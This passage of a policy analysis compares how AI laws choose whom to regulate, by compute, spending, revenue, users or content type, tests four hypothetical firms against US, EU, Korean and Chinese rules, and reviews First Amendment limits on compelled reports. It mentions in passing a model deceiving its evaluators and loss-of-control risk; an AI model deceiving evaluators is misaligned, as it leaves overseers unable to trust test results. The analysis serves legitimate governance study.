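Unlike a compute threshold, a spending threshold stays relevant as algorithms improve. A company that spends billions on AI probably has strong models, whether the money goes to one huge training run or hundreds of experiments. A spending threshold also covers companies that keep their best models for their own staff. It works badly for a new laboratory that has just raised a lot of money and not yet spent it.

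Dollar thresholds also go out of date. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending was growing fourfold each year. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act starts at $10 billion over three years. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the bill counts spending on development, training, security and evaluation, while Anthropic's figure presumably includes the cost of serving customers. But a threshold the drafters meant for the very largest developers could soon cover many more.

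Revenue is a weaker measure because it shows whether customers like a product. A laboratory could build a very dangerous model, use it only for research and earn nothing from it.

Tested capability comes closest to what officials want to know. Executive Order 14409 relies on it for hacking, and Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act tells the Commerce Department to give particular weight to whether a model can do what developers would have to report. But capability is hard to test. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) found that much of a federal framework OpenAI proposed in June 2026 depended on measurements that don't exist yet. There was no accepted way to measure loss of control or how far AI was speeding up its own development, and the field had not agreed on methods even for cyber and biological dangers.

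Khan also noticed that OpenAI's plan would let a company release its model if the government's testers missed their deadline, so the capability test would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time. Khan thinks a government-run assessment could work for the roughly five frontier laboratories. It would not work for every model in the world, so somebody has to decide which models to test. Training compute is a cruder measure than a capability test, but it is the obvious way to choose them.

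Counting users makes sense when the harm depends on reach. Several laws already do this to a limited extent. India imposes extra duties on social networks with more than 5 million users, and the EU considers the number of registered business users when it decides whether to designate a model. But a biology tool with 50 expert users might do more harm than a photo app with 50 million. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer also can't count how many people use it.

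A rule based on the type of content avoids the problem of size because it applies to a two-person start-up as much as to Google, but this breadth is also a drawback. Fraud with a cloned voice is equally harmful whoever made the tool, so there is little reason to exempt small companies from a rule meant to address fraud. For catastrophic risk, such a rule would cover the wrong developers, since a convincing fake photograph doesn't indicate that the model behind it can help with a weapon.

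### Four invented firms

Four hypothetical firms illustrate the differences. Firm A is a start-up whose image and voice model took 10^23 operations to train and has 20 million users. Firm B is a laboratory that has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. Over the past 36 months it has earned $2 billion and spent $12 billion on AI. Firm C owns a cluster with a capacity of 2 × 10^20 operations per second but trains no models. Firm D took another company's open-weight model, which had been trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, and trained it further with another 6 × 10^25.

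The table assumes that all four firms are American, and that A, B and D rent their computing power and sell to the public in every country listed. It also assumes that B earned more than $500 million last year, and that C's cluster is in one American data centre, has links fast enough to count under Biden's order, and serves no Chinese customers. Finally, it assumes that D earned less than $50 million over 36 months and keeps its new weights private.

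| Rule and status | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | Firm D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Nothing | Reports on training, security and test results | Reports location and capacity | Unclear |
| California's SB 53 (in force) | Nothing | Publishes a framework; files quarterly summaries and incident reports | Nothing | Arguably files incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Nothing | Middle tier | Nothing | Bottom tier |
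| AI Incident Reporting Act (proposed) | Reports if designated | Reports if designated | Nothing | Reports if designated |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Nothing | May offer early access if the model is good enough at hacking | Nothing | May offer early access if the model is good enough at hacking |
| EU AI Act (in force) | Marks its output | Notifies the Commission; reports serious incidents; marks its output | Nothing | Notifies the Commission; reports serious incidents; marks its output |
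| South Korea's AI Basic Act (in force) | Labels its output | Labels its output; may have to submit safety results | Nothing | Labels its output; safety duty unclear |
| China's content rules (in force) | Files its service; labels its output | Files its service; labels its output | Nothing | Files its service; labels its output |

#### The laboratory that spends too much to be large

Firm B's model has used three times the computing power set by the American threshold, and B has spent $2 billion more than the FRONTIER Act requires for its top tier. But B falls in the middle tier because its revenue is below the $5 billion also required for the top one. B would therefore not need a licensed outside body to judge whether its safety framework is adequate.

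B can spend $12 billion on AI, so it can pay for an assessor. The sponsors may have wanted to protect companies that can't afford so much oversight, but B isn't one of them. If anything, B may be under more pressure to release a model early, because it spends six times what it earns.

The FRONTIER Act repeats the test on the first day of every month. If B's revenue doubled each year, B would reach the top tier after about 16 months, by which time it could have trained another model or two. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test and keeping the spending test. That would be better than letting a company qualify by passing either test, which would put a bank with large revenues in the top tier if it had ever trained one big model.

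#### The firm that crosses the line on somebody else's computing

Firm D used only 6 × 10^25 operations itself, which would have cost about $84 million at the price assumed earlier. But the FRONTIER Act adds the original training to any later refinement:

5 × 10^25 + 6 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26

D is therefore a frontier developer. A rival that trained a model from scratch with 9 × 10^25 operations would not be, even though it used 50% more than D did. This would be odd if the threshold were meant to measure a company's resources, but it is reasonable as a measure of the computation that went into the model, which is the better guide to what the model can do.

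California counts the same way when it defines a frontier model. But under the text that Counsel Stack reproduces, a frontier developer must be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. D could argue that it had a frontier model without being a frontier developer, because another company did almost half the work. The state could answer that the threshold itself includes the original run. D's argument would be harder to make under the federal bill, which doesn't refer to what the person has used.

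Biden's order had a bigger gap. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) points out that it did not specify whether computing used for later refinement counted at all. Commerce's proposed rule did not settle the question, so D could reasonably have argued that it did not have to report anything.

EU law covers D for a different reason. The original model was already above 10^25, and D's extra training used 120 per cent of the original's training compute, far more than the one-third above which a modifier normally counts as a provider.

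The American approach can also cover developers it surely wasn't meant for. If a hospital downloads an open-weight model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tunes it slightly on its own records, the combined total is above 10^26, so on a literal reading the hospital has trained a frontier model. The bill refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", and the hospital's lawyers would say that only substantial fine-tuning counts. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for a substantial modification, which might settle the question, but a minimum share like the EU's would be simpler.

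Moran's bill has its own drafting problem. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a "covered model" in a way that causes it to meet a threshold, but it defines a covered model as one that Commerce has already designated. If the open model was too weak to be designated, Commerce could cover D only as the developer of a new model.

D may not know that it has exceeded the threshold. If the original developer never published its training compute, D would need to estimate it. Given Epoch AI's typical error of a factor of 2.2 in either direction, the original could have used anything from 2.3 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 operations. D's total would then be between 8.3 × 10^25 and 1.7 × 10^26, a range that includes the threshold. The EU has a fallback figure for modifiers who can't find out the original model's compute, but the American laws don't.

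Cases like D's are likely to become more common as open models improve. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. When a developer reports that its model has a worrying hacking skill, officials may therefore have about half a year before anyone can download and modify a model with a similar skill.

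#### The popular app that no frontier law notices

Firm A doesn't have to report anything under the American frontier laws and bills, unless Commerce designates it under Moran's bill. Even if many scammers use A's tool to clone voices and ask parents for bail money, no federal law requires A to tell the government. A must mark or label what it generates in the EU, South Korea and China, and India would require labels too. Only China would require A to submit a filing before opening to the public.

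Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't help much. When the Commission set out its guidelines in 2025, The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 and another 126 that might be above it. A threshold at that level would produce hundreds of reports, mostly about models that nobody uses for deception. It still wouldn't cover A, whose model is exactly at 10^23 and not above it.

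A's 20 million users are a better reason to require reports from it. Once A passed some number of users, a sensible rule might require it to report complaints about impersonation and how often its safeguards fail. No law in the table requires such reports regularly.

#### The cluster that trains nothing

Biden's order, since revoked, was the only measure that required Firm C to report. Romney's bill would have covered it too, but the bill lapsed. The frontier laws don't cover Firm C because they apply to those who train models, and it doesn't train any.

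A duty to report clusters would produce many useless reports from companies like C. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* found that companies other than the leading laboratories use much of the world's AI computing power. The reports also wouldn't directly name the developers that matter most. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, so their cloud companies would file the reports.

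But an operator can change what a cluster is used for much faster than a government can write a law. C, which has the equivalent of about 202,000 H100s, could train a model to 10^26 operations in about two weeks at 40 per cent utilisation. Under current rules, American officials would have no particular reason to know that C exists. If they did know, they could at least ask how it was being used, and they might be able to check part of the answer. Ansari describes software that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who is trying to disguise the work.

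## Why governments choose different targets

Firm A's voice-cloning tool and Firm B's large model worry officials for different reasons, which is part of why the laws differ. The rest of the difference depends on what a government can legally demand, how many reports its staff can handle, and whether a president, a ministry or a legislature writes the rule. There are too few cases to prove how much each factor matters, but some explanations fit the evidence much better than others.

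### The harm officials fear

A fake video can come from any of millions of users, and it does much of its harm to people who don't know it is fake. A label can reach those people in a way that a report to a ministry can't. By contrast, only a few companies can train a frontier model. The public can't protect itself against a model that helps somebody make a weapon, so it makes sense for officials to question those companies.

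California's SB 53 uses similar reasoning in its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the definition excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. A developer therefore has to consider what its own model adds to a danger.

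Fear of deception explains India's rules well, but not American federal law. Congress has worried about deepfakes since 2019 and still hasn't required anyone to label them. Biden's 2023 order addressed both kinds of harm, but companies had to report only on models, computing clusters and foreign cloud customers.

The two kinds of harm also overlap. One voice-cloning company may supply thousands of fraudsters, so officials could learn a lot by questioning it. And once a developer releases a model's weights, the danger no longer comes only from a few companies.

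### Compelled speech in the United States

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a right not to speak, so a law that makes a company publish or report something may violate it. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, describe three tests that courts use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what somebody must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive.
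- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech, such as advertising. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and demand no more than necessary.
- *Zauderer* review, which takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case, is the most lenient. It allows the government to require "purely factual and uncontroversial" commercial disclosures that reasonably relate to a substantial interest and aren't unduly burdensome.

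The outcome often depends on which test the judge applies. In 2018 the Supreme Court refused to apply *Zauderer* to notices that California required in crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion is a controversial subject. Companies have since made the same argument about subjects well outside politics. Courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate, for example, because scientists disagree about the risk.

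#### A label on a parody

In 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, published a video in which AI imitated Kamala Harris's voice. He then challenged AB 2839, a California law on deceptive election media. The law let anyone who received such material sue for damages, and it allowed parody only with a disclaimer.

In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), a federal judge in the Eastern District of California accepted that the state had a compelling interest in protecting elections. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, for instance, voters received robocalls in which a fake Biden voice told them not to vote. But the state's law failed strict scrutiny because there were narrower options, such as covering only false statements about when and where to vote, or allowing only harmed candidates to sue. The judge also found the law too vague, since nobody can reliably say which videos will hurt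 a candidate.

The judge also rejected the disclaimer requirement. The law's rules on text size would have made the disclaimer fill the whole screen in many videos, and the judge wrote that a compulsory disclaimer on satire "would kill the joke". The order permanently bars California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs.

It is unclear whether a smaller label would have survived. When the court first blocked the law in October 2024, it suggested that labelling requirements alone might have been acceptable, according to *Court Enjoins California's Anti-Political Deepfakes Law* (2024) on Eric Goldman's blog. In 2025 the court found that removing the size rule wouldn't help, because the remaining law would require labels on satire but not on more harmful fakes. A label on all realistic AI content would avoid that problem but still compel political speech, so the EU's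 rule on disclosing deepfakes would be at serious risk in an American court. A hidden watermark that the toolmaker adds would probably be easier to defend, because it doesn't interrupt anybody's message.

California lost a second case over AB 2655, which required large platforms to deal with election deepfakes. Without addressing free speech, the same judge ruled that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for what users post, according to Particle.news' *Federal Judge Strikes Down California's Election Deepfake Ban*.

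#### Reports about a company's own business

The most relevant rulings on reports come from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California children's safety law that required online businesses to report to the state on whether their services might expose children to harmful content. California argued that the reports were confidential, but the court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when only the government reads the speech. It applied strict scrutiny and blocked the requirement, because businesses had to give opinions about what was harmful.

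A year later, in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld a different kind of reporting requirement. If a drug costs at least $100 a month and its price rises by 10 per cent or more in a year, Oregon requires the maker to report the drug's costs, revenue and profit and to explain the increase. The majority treated both the figures and the explanation as commercial speech and held that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea, dissenting in part, would have struck down the required explanation but accepted the reporting of prices and sales.

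That case may reach the Supreme Court, which asked the federal government for its view in June 2026 (Scherer, 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). Elon Musk's company xAI has filed a brief, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*.

On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled on two Californian climate laws. It found that the state can probably make large companies report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). The state probably can't make them report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, or assess their financial risks from climate change. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that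 the court separated facts about past operations from predictions and value judgements on a contested subject. The ruling is preliminary, and the trial court still has to hear the full case.

The first big test for AI concerns AB 2013, a Californian law that makes developers of generative AI publish a summary of their training data. xAI sued, and in March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help the public compare products, but used intermediate scrutiny and warned that xAI might still win. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, argues for a more relaxed test when a law helps accurate information about products to circulate. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can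 California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

#### How far the objection reaches reports on models

No court seems to have ruled on a frontier model law yet, so the table extrapolates from the other cases.

| Required information | Closest precedent | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| Location and capacity of a cluster | A company's own emissions | Good |
| Date and description of a theft of model weights | A company's own emissions | Good |
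| A company's existing safety policy | A 2024 ruling on social networks, which suggested that states may require existing policies | Fairly good |
| Assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Risk reports on children and climate | Doubtful |
| Visible label on political satire | *Kohls v. Bonta* | Poor |

Keeping reports confidential may make a reporting requirement harder to defend in court. The Ninth Circuit treated emissions figures as commercial speech partly because investors use them, and Bernal relied on the interests of customers, but neither group sees a confidential report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, lawmakers amended SB 53 so that developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state instead of publishing them. The change protects trade secrets, but it weakens the argument that the summaries help people choose a product.

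The state would still have a good argument for incident reports. Preventing mass casualties is surely a compelling interest, and a short factual form for a handful of companies is a narrow way to serve it. A ruling against such forms would also threaten the accident reports that airlines already file, so judges would probably be cautious. The quarterly risk summaries are more vulnerable to legal challenge because companies must give judgements in them. A legislature could reduce the legal risk by requiring companies to report only which tests they ran and the results, and leaving the assessment to officials.

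#### Governments with fewer limits

European law also protects free expression, but courts there generally ask whether a restriction is proportionate rather than starting from a presumption against compelled statements. The EU also based the AI Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market, which applies equally to image generators and frontier models. India's constitution permits "reasonable restrictions" on speech for purposes such as public order. Chinese courts cannot strike down a national law for violating free speech.

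Legal power therefore explains much of the difference in targets. The governments that require labels nationally face weaker constitutional limits than the US federal government does, and Biden relied on a defence statute that fits large models much better than ordinary pictures. Legal power doesn't explain everything, since Congress could probably require toolmakers to add watermarks but hasn't.

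### Whether anyone can read the reports

The platform in the earlier example received 500,000 unlabelled synthetic posts a day. No agency could read a report on each one. Labelling leaves the job of reviewing each post to the audience, which may be the main practical reason governments prefer labels to reports for synthetic content.

A reporting duty that covers many organisations can take time to put into effect, as the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) shows. Congress passed the act in March 2022. It will require operators of critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power companies, to report serious hacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But the agency must first write a rule that settles who must report and which incidents count.

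CISA published a draft rule in April 2024, and the act required a final rule within 18 months. CISA then postponed the rule from October 2025 to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) reports that a funding lapse at CISA's parent department delayed extra public meetings until June. CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October, according to *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Paubox. The White House still hadn't cleared it on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The reporting duty had still not begun more than four and a half years after Congress passed the act.

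The main dispute was over scope. *Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure Delayed to 2026* says the rule would cover more than 300,000 organisations. Companies objected to that number and to a definition of "incident" that they thought would bring the agency too many minor reports, according to Wiley's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). They also objected to overlap with other rules and to handing over sensitive information.

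If one in a hundred of these organisations reported a single incident a year, the agency would get 3,000 reports, or about 12 every working day. Fifteen frontier developers filing every quarter would send 60 reports a year. A high threshold for models therefore avoids most of the volume that CIRCIA would create. It doesn't guarantee a quick rule, though. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to report under its 2024 proposal and still didn't finish the rule in time.

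California moved faster because SB 53 itself defines who must report and what counts as an incident. Its duties began about three months after the governor signed it. Moran's bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to decide which models count, which seems optimistic judging by CIRCIA.

Receiving only a few reports doesn't make them easy to understand. An official who reads that a model deceived its evaluators needs to know whether the test was sound, and few people outside the laboratories can judge that. Hiring is hard even in an established field like cybersecurity. Geller (2026), in *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*, reports that CISA had hundreds of critical vacancies while it was finishing its rule, although it was close to filling them.

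Reviewing confidentiality claims also takes staff. By May 2020, drug makers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports to Oregon, more than four per report. The state had never published anything that a company claimed as a trade secret, so either all the claims were valid or officials chose not to contest them. AI developers would probably claim trade secrets at least as often. California avoids some of this work by exempting incident reports from its public records law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains.

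An agency also needs to be able to act on a report. According to the same alert, California may pass incident reports to the federal government. That matters if a foreign government has stolen a model's weights, since a state emergency office can't do much about espionage. The European Commission has more options because it can evaluate or restrict a model after receiving a report.

### Presidents, ministries and legislatures

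The executive branch can issue and withdraw rules quickly, as Biden's order and its revocation showed. India's ministry gave ten days' notice of its labelling rules and dropped a permission requirement for untested models after two weeks.

Legislatures are slower, and a study is often the first thing they can agree on. The deepfake reports to Congress cost little and imposed nothing on companies, so few people had reason to oppose them. California took a similar route. Governor Newsom vetoed a broader AI safety bill in 2024 and convened a group of experts, whose recommendations partly shaped SB 53 a year later, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025).

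This pattern has many exceptions. Trump's January 2021 order on identity checks for cloud customers survived two changes of president, but it has not led to a final rule. CIRCIA is a statute and should last, but it has depended on an agency at every step. The EU's legislators imposed duties directly and then postponed some of them. Which branch of government imposes a duty seems to explain how fast it arrives and how long it lasts better than whether it targets content or models.

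### Cases that don't fit

Neither a pressing local danger nor a wish to keep the number of reports manageable really explains South Korea's frontier duty, because in the ministry's view it applied to no model at first.

Imitation better explains South Korea's threshold of 10^26 operations, which also appears in Biden's order, the laws of California and New York, and China's draft export list. Copying the threshold saves drafters work and lets a company do one calculation for several governments. But the White House reportedly chose it to suit the models of 2023, which is a poor reason to use it now.

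A country's choice of target may depend partly on which agency was given the job, because agencies tend to regulate what they already know how to regulate. China's internet regulator asks about content, while its commerce ministry proposed thresholds for computing power and parameters when it turned to exports. That difference is hard to explain if a government is treated as a single decision-maker. The American bureau that controls chip exports likewise asks about chips.

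### One target or several

Supporters of rules that cover only synthetic content can point out that cloned voices and fake nudes are already hurting people, while mass-casualty risks from frontier models are still forecasts. Content rules also don't go out of date when training gets cheaper. But a labelling rule would not have alerted anyone to the Medicare breach.

A law that covers only frontier models does not restrict ordinary speech and burdens few companies. The judge in *Kohls* argued that victims of deceptive media can already sue for defamation or invasion of privacy. That works if the victim can find the person responsible. Nobody identified who made the fake Pentagon photograph, and a parent tricked into wiring bail money to a stranger is unlikely to find the scammer.

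Reports on computing power alone would come earliest and probably be the easiest to defend in an American court, since a data centre's address and capacity are plain facts about a company's property. They would also reveal less to a spy than a list of a model's dangerous abilities. But officials would still need the legal authority to ask what the computers were being used for.

The best argument for combining duties is that officials can check one report against another. Romney's 2024 bill would have let a single office do this. But a court could strike down a whole combined law because of one part. The Ninth Circuit sent California's emissions law back to the trial court to decide whether the part on suppliers and customers can be separated from the rest. If it can't, the state will probably lose the whole law, including the part the appeals court had just approved, according to Morrison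 Foerster. A legislature that required both labels on political videos and reports of stolen model weights in one act would run the same risk unless each duty could work without the other.

Agencies can cross-check reports even if the duties are in separate laws and the reports go to different offices, provided that the agencies may compare what they receive. Separate laws could serve both viewers, who need the label, and officials, who need the incident report and the cluster's capacity. CIRCIA's critics would add that a company shouldn't have to describe the same incident on several forms.
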